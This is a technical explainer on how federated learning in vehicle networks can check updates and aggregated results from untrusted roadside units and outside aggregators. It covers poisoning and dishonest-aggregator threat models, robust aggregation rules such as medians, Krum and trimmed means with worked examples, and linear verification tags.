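# Verifying results from untrusted edge nodes in federated learning

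## How roadside units and outside aggregators take part in federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model while the training data stays on the devices that collected it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, the vector of changes to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too bulky to collect. Data from connected vehicles can also be too private to collect, since it reveals routes, driving habits and home addresses. Xu and Liu (2024), in *A Conditional Privacy-Preserving Identity-Authentication Scheme for Federated Learning*, list trajectory prediction, driver assistance and traffic forecasting among federated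 learning's uses on the road.

The aggregator combines the participants' updates. In the original design it is a central server, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants must still place some trust in it. In vehicle networks, the aggregator is often a roadside unit (RSU), a radio and computing box that serves the vehicles in its range, or a company hired for its computing power. An RSU is one kind of edge node, a computer near the devices that trains models, combines updates or relays them.

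### One round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, the standard algorithm, the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model. Each one makes several passes over its own data by gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the parameters would lower the error on them, moves a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. It then reports back, and the server takes an average in which participants with more data count for more:

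w_new = w_old + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·Δ_K

Here w_old is the model at the start of the round, Δ_k is the update from participant k, n_k is the number of training examples that participant holds, and n is the total number of examples over the K participants in the round. McMahan and colleagues average the trained models instead of the updates, which gives the same w_new. The next round starts from w_new.

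Suppose three vehicles hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates for one parameter are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The correct weighted average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.01. An aggregator that leaves out the third vehicle gets +0.125, and one that weights all three equally gets about +0.067. Both errors push the parameter in the wrong direction, and a vehicle that receives only the new model can't detect them because it has access only to its own update.

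Honest updates often disagree because vehicles meet different traffic. Data whose distribution differs from one participant to another is called non-IID. In *BlocksecRT-DETR*, Tahera, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by splitting 7,481 annotated street images among five participants and removing one kind of object from each share, so that one participant trained without any trams and another without any pedestrians. Participants can also differ in how much data they hold, or in when and where they collected it. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that honest updates may then already look like outliers, which makes it harder to detect bad updates by how unusual they look.

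### Adding a layer at the roadside

A cloud server can reach many vehicles over a slow and unpredictable connection, while a roadside unit has a fast link to the few vehicles near it. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. After each device takes κ₁ gradient steps, its edge server averages the models of the devices it serves and sends the average back to them. After κ₂ of these edge averages, the cloud averages the edge servers' models, weighting each by the total amount of data used to train it. With κ₁ = 10 and κ₂ = 5, the cloud receives one model from each edge server every 50 gradient steps.

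When each layer averages once, the result equals that of the flat formula. If the first two vehicles in the example are under RSU A and the third is under RSU B, A reports +0.125 on 400 examples, B reports −0.1 on 600, and the cloud computes 0.4 × 0.125 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.01, as before. But the cloud now works from an average and a count for each RSU, and it has to trust both numbers. If A reports 4,000 examples instead of 400, the cloud's result becomes about +0.096, even though A has not changed any updates.

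The convergence analysis by Liu and colleagues also supports averaging more often at the edge. For a fixed number of steps between cloud averages, this keeps the model closer to what centralised training would have produced. However, the cloud cannot observe most of the averaging in this more efficient setting.

Vehicle systems use variations of this pattern. Xu and Liu use all three layers: vehicles sign their updates, RSUs check the signatures and average the updates, and the cloud averages the RSUs' results. Tahera and colleagues don't use the cloud. Instead, each RSU in a committee averages the same updates, and the committee then agrees on the result. *FL-BC-IDS* (Alwash, Aljabbari and colleagues, 2026) trains an intrusion detector built from decision trees. Its RSUs pool the trees from the vehicles, and the top layer gives every validated RSU model equal weight. An RSU therefore can't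 gain influence at the top layer by inflating its count, but an RSU at a quiet junction has as much influence as one at a busy junction.

### Three jobs for an edge node, and how each can go wrong

An edge node can supply its own update, combine updates from others, or train on behalf of devices too weak to do it themselves. Some nodes do more than one of these at once.

Roadside units with cameras or sensors collect useful traffic data, so *Federated Learning with Assured Privacy and Reputation-Driven Incentives for Internet of Vehicles* counts roadside equipment among the data holders that train locally. A roadside unit that does this is a participant like any car and can fail in the same ways. It can poison the model by sending an update designed to damage it. In the simplest attack that Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) describe in *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated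 Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems*, the attacker joins the round, receives the model and replies with random parameters without doing any training. A participant can also free-ride. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Nautilus*, describe vehicles that train less than the roadside unit assigned, upload nearly empty updates, or understate their resources to get lighter work. Dang and colleagues add stale and replayed updates, which are a greater risk when participants report at different times. In a Sybil attack, one vehicle uses stolen or invented identities to pose as many.

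A node that combines updates has more options:

- It can drop some of them. Wu and colleagues expect this of untrusted RSUs, and *PRoVeFL* (2026) expects it of malicious servers.
- It can replace an honest update with a fake one, or slip extra fakes into the sum. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, build their threat model on these two moves together with dropping.
- It can change the weights, by misreporting a count as RSU A did above or by making up the value it reports. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, are concerned with the single weighted value that each edge server sends to the cloud, which the edge server can simply fabricate.
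- It can return last round's result and skip the work, as *More Efficient and Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Aggregation Scheme* (2024) supposes.
- It can combine everything correctly and then send the participants a different model, another of the cases in *PRoVeFL*.
- It can tilt the round before any training starts. An RSU that schedules the work might favour one brand of car, or order a vehicle to compress its update too hard and then blame the poor result on the vehicle's connection; both examples come from Wu and colleagues.

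The survey *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which edge servers do training for others. Users of augmented and virtual reality pass heavy processing to the servers, which train a shared model among themselves by federated learning. A cheap roadside sensor or an old car could hand over its work in the same way. Everything that can go wrong with a participant's own update can also go wrong when a node trains for another device, and that device has no result of its own to compare with the node's. The node can make one pass over the data instead of five, use a tenth of the examples, or return the old model with a little noise added.

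Joo and colleagues note that firmware bugs, memory faults and a crash halfway through sending can produce the same bad values as an attack. They design for attacks partly because a scheme that handles them also handles accidental errors.

### Why an aggregator would cheat

A carmaker that trains a model for its own fleet wants the model to work, but it may hire an outside company to aggregate the updates. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, assigns aggregation to a third party chosen for its computing and communication resources. Unless its contract says otherwise, such a company gains nothing from a better model, so it may skimp on the computation even for a small saving.

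Papers on verification most often name saving computation as the motive for returning wrong results. In *VFL* (2020), the server does less of the aggregation to save computation, or forges the result to influence the model. In *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Aggregation for Federated Learning*, a self-interested server also returns wrong results to save computing resources. *A Practical Cross-Device Federated Learning Framework over 5G Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes such behavior to laziness.

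Threat models assume that a node may skip work to save computation, but skipping plain averaging seems to save very little. Averaging ten updates to the 1.66-million-parameter image network that McMahan and colleagues tested takes about 17 million multiplications and additions, which a current processor finishes in a fraction of a second. The motive is more believable when the updates arrive encrypted, because arithmetic on encrypted numbers takes far more computation. It is most believable for a node paid to train for others, since training takes most of the computation in a round.

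A node may also misbehave for reasons other than saving computation. Joo and colleagues assume that different organisations, with no reason to trust one another, may run neighbouring edge servers. An intruder may also take over an honest operator's machine, and Dang and colleagues consider roadside nodes attractive targets because the updates of many devices pass through them. The security literature on vehicles was slow to allow for this. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) noted that many authors treated roadside units as fully trusted, and objected that the devices themselves cannot be assumed to be.

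### Semi-honest, semi-trusted and malicious

A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from the messages it receives; *FastSecAgg* (2020) gives this standard definition. A semi-honest aggregator always returns the right sum, so its results don't need verifying. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. "Byzantine" means much the same, and *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) applies it both to participants that behave arbitrarily and to those that try to disrupt training.

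"Semi-trusted" falls somewhere in between and has no fixed meaning. *Privacy Preservation Among Honest-but-Curious Edge Nodes* (2022) uses it alongside "untrustworthy", as if the two differed only in degree, and does not count even its honest-but-curious edge nodes as trusted. Related terms are also used inconsistently. In *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), the "semi-malicious" server trains honestly but manipulates the choice of participants. Yang and colleagues call their aggregation server semi-honest but, in the same sentence, let it return wrong results, which the usual definition rules out. The list of deviations a paper allows is a safer guide than the label, because a scheme that is secure against a "semi-trusted" RSU may assume that the RSU returns correct results.

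Joo and colleagues model the same edge server as semi-honest towards its devices, because it operates under service agreements, but as malicious towards the cloud.

### Hiding updates and fixing them in place

Updates leak information about the data behind them. For example, McMahan and colleagues point out that for some text models based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the aggregator learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In one common construction, two vehicles agree on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so each message looks random and the mask cancels in the sum. If one vehicle drives out of range halfway through, the mask stays in the total, so a practical protocol needs a way to recover.

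Masking protects only what the sum of the updates does not reveal. A server might want to control who is selected for a round, because if it picks accomplices and one victim, it can subtract the accomplices' updates from the total to get the victim's. Masking also does not stop the aggregator from reporting a false sum.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Wang and colleagues use Pedersen commitments. A participant with update w picks a random number s and computes g^w · h^s, where g and h are public constants. The result hides w, but the participant cannot later claim to have committed to a different update. Multiplying two of these commitments gives g^(w₁+w₂) · h^(s₁+s₂), a commitment to the sum of the updates, which is useful for checking an aggregator. Wu and colleagues apply a commitment to the work plan. Before the roadside unit (RSU) sends out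 its schedule for the round, it posts a hash of the schedule, a short digital fingerprint, on a blockchain, so it cannot later change the schedule undetected.

### Three questions, and why a signature answers none of them

Checking a result can mean any of three things:

1. Did the aggregator compute the combination correctly?
2. Did the participant do the training it claims to have done?
3. Is the update harmless?

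Whether an RSU aggregates correctly, whether a vehicle trains as instructed and whether an update is harmful are separate questions. An RSU can correctly add ten updates even if one is poisoned. A vehicle can train exactly as instructed and still produce a harmful update because someone mislabelled its images. A vehicle that skips training and returns the model unchanged has cheated, but it does little damage beyond diluting the other vehicles' contributions. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) describes checks on aggregation, in which the server can obtain a valid proof only by carrying out the steps correctly. Wu and colleagues likewise separate proof of aggregation from proof of training. The five main approaches to verification address different questions, so readers can't tell from the word "verifiable" in a paper's title what the scheme verifies.

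Many vehicle schemes use digital signatures. The sender uses a private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Al Mallah and colleagues single out the random-parameter attack as hard to stop when the attacker has a properly registered car. The car receives the model, fills a vector with random numbers, signs it with a valid signature and sends it in. Under the rules of Tahera and colleagues, each RSU would check the signature and confirm that the car had not already submitted an update in this round, then add the vector to the weighted sum. Every honest RSU would arrive at the same poisoned average, and the committee would agree on it and record its hash in the ledger. Al Mallah and colleagues tested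 such attacks in a simulation of downtown Toronto, where up to ten vehicles per round trained a model to predict traffic speeds. The attacks slowed the training and made the model less accurate.

A car's signature on its update vector does not constrain what a roadside unit (RSU) does with the vector afterwards, and an RSU's own signature on the new model would prove only that the RSU issued it. A car can sign random numbers as easily as the result of an hour's training, and the signature check does not assess whether the vector's contents are harmful.

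Signatures let the system reject messages from outsiders and detect tampering on the radio link. In Xu and Liu's scheme, vehicles take part under pseudonyms. Once someone has established by other means that a vehicle's updates are false, the traffic authority can trace its pseudonym to the real vehicle and expel it. Wang and colleagues have each participant sign its commitment, so that the aggregator cannot invent an update and attribute it to an honest participant. A separate cryptographic proof verifies the sum.

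## The case for screening updates statistically

Mislabelled images can make even an honestly trained update harmful. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines label poisoning as the case where some participants hold wrongly labelled data but otherwise follow the protocol exactly. These participants would all pass a check for honest training.

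Advocates of screening examine the updates themselves and replace the average with a rule that limits how far any one update can move the model. The same rule applies whether an update is bad because of a mislabelled dataset, a broken camera, a garbled transmission or a deliberate attack. With most rules, vehicles don't have to compute or send anything extra, and the aggregator needs no cryptography or special processor.

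### One bad update among five

Suppose five vehicles send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10 for one parameter. Their mean is −1.2, which moves the parameter in the opposite direction to four of the five updates. Their median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. If the last vehicle sends −10,000 instead, the mean drops to about −1,999 and the median stays at 1.0. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *ByzFL*, a software library for testing aggregation rules, explain that even one malicious participant can manipulate the mean arbitrarily because averaging is linear.

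Two malicious vehicles out of five can shift the median a little. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the other two are −10, the median is 0.9, the smallest honest value. In general, the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. Three malicious vehicles out of five can set the median to any value.

### Rules for whole updates

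A real update has many parameters, and there are several ways to extend the idea of a middle value to vectors. Write K for the number of participants in the round, f for the number that may be malicious, d for the number of parameters and Δ_i for the update from participant i. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, give formulas for the main rules:

- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each parameter separately.
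- The **trimmed mean** drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the other K − 2f. With f = 1, it drops −10 and 1.1 from the example and returns about 0.97.
- The **geometric median** is the vector z that minimises ‖z − Δ₁‖ + … + ‖z − Δ_K‖, the total distance to all the updates. For a single parameter it is the ordinary median. For more, the aggregator approximates it by repeated steps.
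- **Krum** gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update of −10 scores about 240. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.
- **Centred clipping** starts from the previous round's result v and shortens any update that lies more than τ away from it. One step is v_new = v + (1/K) · Σ (Δ_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖Δ_i − v‖). With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the example gives 0.9. No participant can move the result by more than τ/K in a step.

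The first two rules can combine values from different vehicles into a vector that no vehicle sent. Krum returns one vehicle's update and discards what the others learned, which is a serious loss if the vehicles trained on data from different roads. Most of these rules also ignore the number of training examples reported, so a participant gains nothing by inflating it.

All of them need an honest majority, and some also need a good estimate of f. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) points out that underestimating f lets malicious updates through, while overestimating it discards honest ones.

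### What makes a rule robust

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a formal definition. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any K updates and for every set S containing K − f of them,

‖F(Δ₁, …, Δ_K) − m_S‖² ≤ κ · (the average over S of ‖Δ_i − m_S‖²)

where m_S is the mean of the updates in S. If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared error in estimating the honest mean, and the right side is κ times the variance among the honest updates. A smaller κ is better.

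The bound has to hold for every such set because the aggregator can't identify the honest participants. In the five-vehicle example, −10 might come from an honest vehicle on an unusual road, and one of the others might be malicious. If the honest updates are −10, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, their mean is −1.775 and the median differs from it by 2.775. The squared error is about 0.34 times the variance of the honest updates.

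No rule can have κ below f/(K − 2f). Suppose ten vehicles send updates, three of −1, four of 0 and three of +1, and three of the vehicles are malicious. The honest mean is −3/7 if the malicious vehicles sent the +1s, and +3/7 if they sent the −1s. The aggregator receives the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so its error is at least 3/7 in one of them. The squared error is then at least 9/49, and the honest variance is 12/49. Their ratio is therefore at least 3/4, which equals f/(K − 2f) for K = 10 and f = 3.

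Allouah and colleagues derive these values of κ, up to constant factors, for f < K/2, where r = f/(K − 2f).

| Rule | κ | 10 vehicles, 1 malicious | 10 vehicles, 3 malicious | Order of computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 | 1.31 | dK log K |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 | 1.75 | dK² |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 3.06 | dK |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 3.06 | dK + d/ε², for precision ε |
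| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.13 | 0.75 | |

When one vehicle in ten is malicious, the trimmed mean is close to the limit. For Krum and the two medians, κ stays above 1 no matter how few vehicles are malicious, because these rules discard much of what the honest majority sent.

Screening updates statistically takes a modest amount of computation. Ergisi and colleagues train a network with about 1.3 million parameters. For ten vehicles, Krum compares 45 pairs of updates, which requires computing about 59 million squared differences. For a hundred vehicles, the number rises to about 6.5 billion, which is still manageable for a roadside computer. Some rules scale much worse. Minimum diameter averaging searches for the most tightly packed group of K − f updates, and with 100 vehicles and f = 30 there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible groups.

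### Why differing data sets a floor on the error

The example with updates of −1, 0 and +1 works only because honest vehicles send different updates. If they all sent the same update, any rule that satisfies the definition would return it exactly. Over a whole training run, differences between honest updates therefore limit how good the model can get.

A participant's gradient is the direction and rate at which its own error changes as the parameters change. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches a model at which the squared length of the honest average gradient is at most 4κG² + C/T, where T is the number of rounds and C depends on the starting model. Longer training shrinks the second term but not the first. They cite an earlier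 result showing that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/K)·G². A better rule can bring the error closer to this limit, but only more similar data or fewer malicious participants can lower the limit.

Differences in participants' data also reduce the number of malicious participants that any rule can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that for some simple problems, such as fitting a straight line by least squares, no fixed G² can bound the disagreement between gradients. They let the bound grow with the average gradient, to G² + B²·‖average gradient‖², and prove that no algorithm can give a guarantee once the malicious fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is the familiar one half when B = 0 and falls to one quarter when B² = 2. Below it, with f malicious participants out of K, the minimum error grows in proportion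 to f/(K − (2 + B²)f). With B² = 2 and ten participants, going from one malicious participant to two therefore multiplies the minimum error by six.

Another test used handwritten digits, with each of ten honest participants holding images of a single digit and one to nine malicious participants added. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. The limit given in many papers, that fewer than half of the participants may be malicious, is therefore too optimistic for a fleet whose vehicles drive in very different places.

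Random noise in training adds to the disagreement. Momentum reduces this noise because each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, which varies less from round to round. But Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, warn that on non-IID data these running averages drift apart, which can make the screening fail. They instead apply momentum at the server, after screening, so devices that take part only occasionally don't have to store anything between rounds. That would suit passing vehicles, but the method is still only as robust as the screening rule it uses.

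### Mixing updates before screening

Nearest-neighbour mixing makes honest updates more alike before a robust rule sees them. The aggregator replaces each update with the average of its K − f nearest updates, counting itself:

y_i = (1/(K − f)) · (sum of the K − f updates nearest to Δ_i)

In the five-vehicle example with f = 1, each of the four honest updates becomes 1.0, and the −10 update becomes about −1.8. The aggregator then applies one of the rules above to the mixed updates. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of dK² operations, the same as Krum.

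*Fixing by Mixing* introduced the method and includes a test on handwritten digits with 17 participants, 4 of them malicious. The data was strongly non-IID because a random draw gave each participant a very uneven mix of digits. Without an attack, accuracy was 98%. Under the worst of five attacks, accuracy fell to 10% with Krum, 19% with the coordinate-wise median, 27% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the geometric median. With mixing, the worst results were between 70% and 79%.

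This improvement is much larger than the theory predicts. After mixing, κ is at most (8f/(K − f))·(κ + 1), which is a useful bound when f is small compared with K. With 4 malicious participants out of 17, 8f/(K − f) is about 2.5, so the bound is worse than the original κ. For groups the size a roadside unit serves, the evidence for mixing is mainly experimental.

### Weighting updates by trust

The rules described so far take their reference point from the updates themselves. FLTrust instead uses a small clean dataset held by the server. As Sheikhi and colleagues describe it, the server evaluates each update on this data to compute a trust score, then weights the updates by their scores.

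Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *FedIDM*, use a related rule. The server computes its own update Δ_s from reference data and gives participant i the weight

α_i = cos(Δ′_i, Δ_s)

where Δ′_i blends the participant's update with recent global updates. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server discards updates whose weight is zero or negative and applies further filters to the rest. This costs only about dK operations for the cosines, plus the work of training on the reference data.

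In principle, a clean reference removes the need for an honest majority, because malicious participants can't alter data that the server already holds, however many of them there are. But such data is hard to get. A carmaker could collect some with its own test cars, but honest vehicles in one city might score poorly against images from another. FedIDM builds its reference from small synthetic datasets that the participants upload, so it has to clean up their labels first, and it assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious.

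In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) learn each participant's weight together with the model. They object that existing rules remove suspicious participants and then weight the rest equally, which can underrepresent some kinds of data. Their method caps each participant's weight and sets some weights to zero. However, it needs two exchanges with every participant per training step, while ordinary training needs one.

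### Recent tests on non-IID data

An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so a rule's average performance over several attacks is not very informative. González and colleagues report accuracy under the most damaging attack they tested, and by that standard many established rules do badly on non-IID data.

Ergisi and colleagues trained an image classifier with ten participants. Three were malicious and could see all the honest updates and coordinate their own. The researchers strengthened every competing robust rule with nearest-neighbour mixing. When the participants' data was similar and training used momentum and ten local steps per round, most rules kept about 80% accuracy even in the worst case. On strongly non-IID data, with one local step and no momentum, small coordinated changes to the updates reduced the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians to 10% accuracy, the same as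 guessing among the ten image classes. With ten local steps, the competing rules, including centred clipping, reached between 10% and 24%.

PRODIGY, their own rule, kept 56% in the first of these non-IID settings and 66% in the second. It looks for a side effect of coordination, which is that colluding participants often send updates more alike than honest ones do. Each update's score is the product of two numbers:

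- Closeness is 1 divided by a sum of squared distances to other updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest.
- Dissimilarity is the spread of the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean.

PRODIGY's aggregator drops the f updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, weighted by score. An update surrounded by near-copies scores poorly even if it is close to everything else. But PRODIGY has no theoretical guarantee yet, and the paper leaves open what an attacker who designs updates to get around the score could do.

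*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) addresses the accuracy loss that robust rules cause when nobody is attacking. It measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and converts it to a score z_i, which measures how unusual that distance is compared with the others. Each update's weight is its reported number of training examples multiplied by exp(−β · max(0, z_i − 3)), where β sets how sharply the weight falls. If no score exceeds 3, the result is exactly the ordinary weighted average. However, a participant could still gain influence by inflating the reported number of examples, because the score does not depend on it.

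The main test again used three malicious participants out of ten and ten classes of image, with moderately non-IID data. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Rule | Small, hard-to-detect changes | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
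| Geometric median | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| FedTether (fixed β) | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 |

FedTether was at or near the top in every column. With 50 participants, 20 of them in each round, it reached 60% under the small changes, about the same as plain averaging and far above Multi-Krum's 23%. The trimmed mean collapsed under noise, probably because it dropped fewer than three values from each end. Dropping three would have kept every parameter within the honest range.

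The first column shows much less damage than Ergisi and colleagues found on non-IID data, where small changes brought plain averaging down to between 10% and 24%. Differences in the attackers probably explain much of this gap. Al-Masri's malicious participants don't coordinate, see other updates or adapt to the defence, so FedTether's good result applies to faulty devices and isolated intruders. Al-Masri leaves colluding attackers to future work.

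Sheikhi and colleagues also take each participant's past behaviour into account. Their rule measures each update's distance from the geometric median and uses a lower and an upper threshold to convert it to a trust value t between 0 and 1. It also keeps a reputation for each participant, updated every round as ρ·(old reputation) + (1 − ρ)·t, where ρ sets how slowly it changes. The rule weights each update by the participant's reputation times the current trust value. They trained an intrusion detector with ten participants on traffic from a private 5G network, and reported accuracies of 98.7% for their rule, 96.2% for Bulyan (which combines Krum with a trimmed mean), 74% for FLTrust, 71% for the coordinate-wise median and 24% for Krum. Their rule reached 85% without reputation and 79% with reputation alone.

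There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The geometric median is guaranteed to work only when fewer than half the participants are malicious. Here seven of the ten were, so the rule probably succeeded because their updates were scattered. If all seven had sent nearly the same update, they would have moved the reference point to it. The results also depend heavily on the thresholds. Raising the upper one from 7 to 20, which lets more distant updates through, cut accuracy to 73%. The paper describes all the improvements as statistically significant, but its p-values are above the usual 0.05 limit for six of the nine comparisons. The p-value for Krum is 0.66, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 75 percentage points over five runs.

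### When plain averaging does better

Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can beat robust rules under label poisoning, which proofs of honest training can't stop. A participant with wrong labels still computes its update by the normal procedure, which limits how far the update can stray from honest ones. If honest updates already differ from each other by about as much, suppressing them with a robust rule does more harm than the poisoned updates would.

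Let δ be the malicious fraction of participants and ξ the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. When poisoned gradients are about as far from that average as the most unusual honest ones, the theoretical error remaining after long training is of the order of δ²ξ² for plain averaging, which matches the lower bound for any practical algorithm. The error is of the order of δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean and δξ² for centred clipping. The trimmed mean's figure is about 1.6 times that of plain averaging at δ = 0.1 and 25 times at δ = 0.4.

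In the experiments, one of ten participants had poisoned labels. When each participant held images of only one class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule on both handwritten digits and photographs, although every rule lost accuracy. When the data was evenly mixed, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for the simplest model.

Ergisi and colleagues saw something similar with reversed updates. On strongly non-IID data, with momentum and ten local steps, plain averaging reached 64% and PRODIGY 47%. Some malicious updates were closer to an honest update than other honest updates were, which may explain the gap, since a filter could then easily remove the wrong participants.

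Plain averaging remains unsafe despite both results, because one sufficiently large update can still destroy the model. But the results weaken the claim that screening is the answer to mislabelled data. Screening helps most clearly against updates far outside the honest range, and a roadside operator that expects only mild errors from vehicles that differ widely may lose accuracy by screening strictly. FedTether leaves the average alone until an update is clearly unusual, which is a reasonable response to this risk.

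### Medians at two layers

When roadside units (RSUs) and the cloud both aggregate updates, screening at both layers can reduce the number of vehicles an attacker needs, even though it seems safer.

In a network of 10 RSUs with 10 vehicles each, every RSU sends the cloud the median of its vehicles' updates, and the cloud takes the median of the 10 results. Six malicious vehicles are a majority at one RSU and can set its result, and six RSUs controlled this way can set the cloud's result. An attacker therefore needs 6 × 6 = 36 well-placed vehicles out of 100, compared with 51 if the cloud took a single median of all 100 updates.

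These figures assume that an attacker needs a strict majority. The usual median of an even number of values is the average of the two middle ones, so an attacker who controls exactly half of the values can supply one of those two and shift the result by any amount. With this median, 5 × 5 = 25 vehicles are enough with two layers and 50 with one. In large systems, the two-layer threshold approaches a quarter of the vehicles, and a third layer would lower it to an eighth.

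The placement of malicious vehicles matters a great deal. If 36 of them are spread evenly, each RSU has three or four and every local median stays within the honest range. But vehicles aren't spread at random. A compromised delivery fleet may work in one district, and someone with invented identities can choose where they appear. An attacker needs even fewer vehicles if some RSUs are at quiet junctions and the cloud gives every RSU equal weight, as in the intrusion detector of Alwash and colleagues. If six of the ten RSUs serve only three vehicles each, 12 malicious vehicles are enough, with two at each of the six.

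Two layers should, however, make bad updates easier to spot, because vehicles near the same RSU see similar traffic and their honest updates should differ less. A system could keep this benefit by letting RSUs remove only extreme updates and forward the rest to the cloud for a final screening, but this would require sending much more data.

### The rule is only as honest as the node that runs it

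Six dishonest RSUs in that example could control the outcome even if every vehicle were honest, because the cloud receives only one result from each RSU and can't check whether it is the median of the vehicles' updates. Screening in the cloud protects the model against a minority of dishonest RSUs. The method doesn't protect the model against a dishonest cloud server, or stop a dishonest RSU from ignoring updates from nearby vehicles.

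Research on screening mostly assumes that the server is honest. González and colleagues describe a trusted server, Al-Masri assumes an honest one, and FedIDM's threat model excludes any change to the server's aggregation rule. But a malicious server can attack the aggregation step or manipulate the global model directly, according to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026).

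Such a server can corrupt the result without breaking the rule. In the five-vehicle example, if the aggregator adds four more updates of −10, five of the nine updates are −10, and so is the correctly computed median. A cryptographic proof that the aggregator ran the screening rule would catch this only if it also covered which updates the aggregator used. The aggregator also normally has to see each update to measure how unusual it is, which conflicts with hiding the updates from it.

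## The case for checking the aggregator's sum with short tags

Because averaging is linear, a single bad update can distort the result, but the result is also easy to check. If every vehicle uses the same linear formula to compute a short tag from its update, the sum of the tags equals the tag of the summed updates. A vehicle can then detect a false total by computing the total's tag and comparing it with the sum of the individual tags, without seeing anyone else's update.

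A verification tag is a short number used to check the aggregator's sum. In one recent scheme, a tag takes up 8 bytes, however large the model is. The aggregator needs no special processor and doesn't have to construct a proof. The check catches errors whether the aggregator skipped work, altered the sum deliberately or had faulty memory. Tags can't show whether the updates are harmless, because they only check the addition.

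### One number per update

In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Yufei Zhou gives an update (x₁, …, x_d) the tag

b = k₁·x₁ + k₂·x₂ + … + k_d·x_d (mod R)

The numbers k₁ to k_d form a secret key that the vehicles share, R is a prime number, and "mod R" means keeping only the remainder after division by R. Take R = 101, the key (7, 11) and three vehicles with two parameters each:

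| | Update | Tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle A | (3, 5) | 21 + 55 = 76 |
| Vehicle B | (4, 1) | 28 + 11 = 39 |
| Vehicle C | (2, 6) | 14 + 66 = 80 |
| Total | (9, 12) | 76 + 39 + 80 = 195, which leaves 94 |

A vehicle that receives the total computes 7 × 9 + 11 × 12 = 195, which also leaves 94, so it accepts the total. If the aggregator omits C's update but adds up all three tags, the vehicle receives (7, 6). It computes 7 × 7 + 11 × 6 = 115, which leaves 14 instead of 94, so it rejects the result.

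When an aggregator adds an error to the total, the check passes only if the error's tag is 0. For any given error, 101 of the 10,201 possible keys produce that tag, so an aggregator that knows nothing about the key has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. Real schemes use a far larger R. Zhou proves that the chance of a successful forgery is at most 1/R and sets R just above 2⁶⁰, so the chance is less than one in 10¹⁸.

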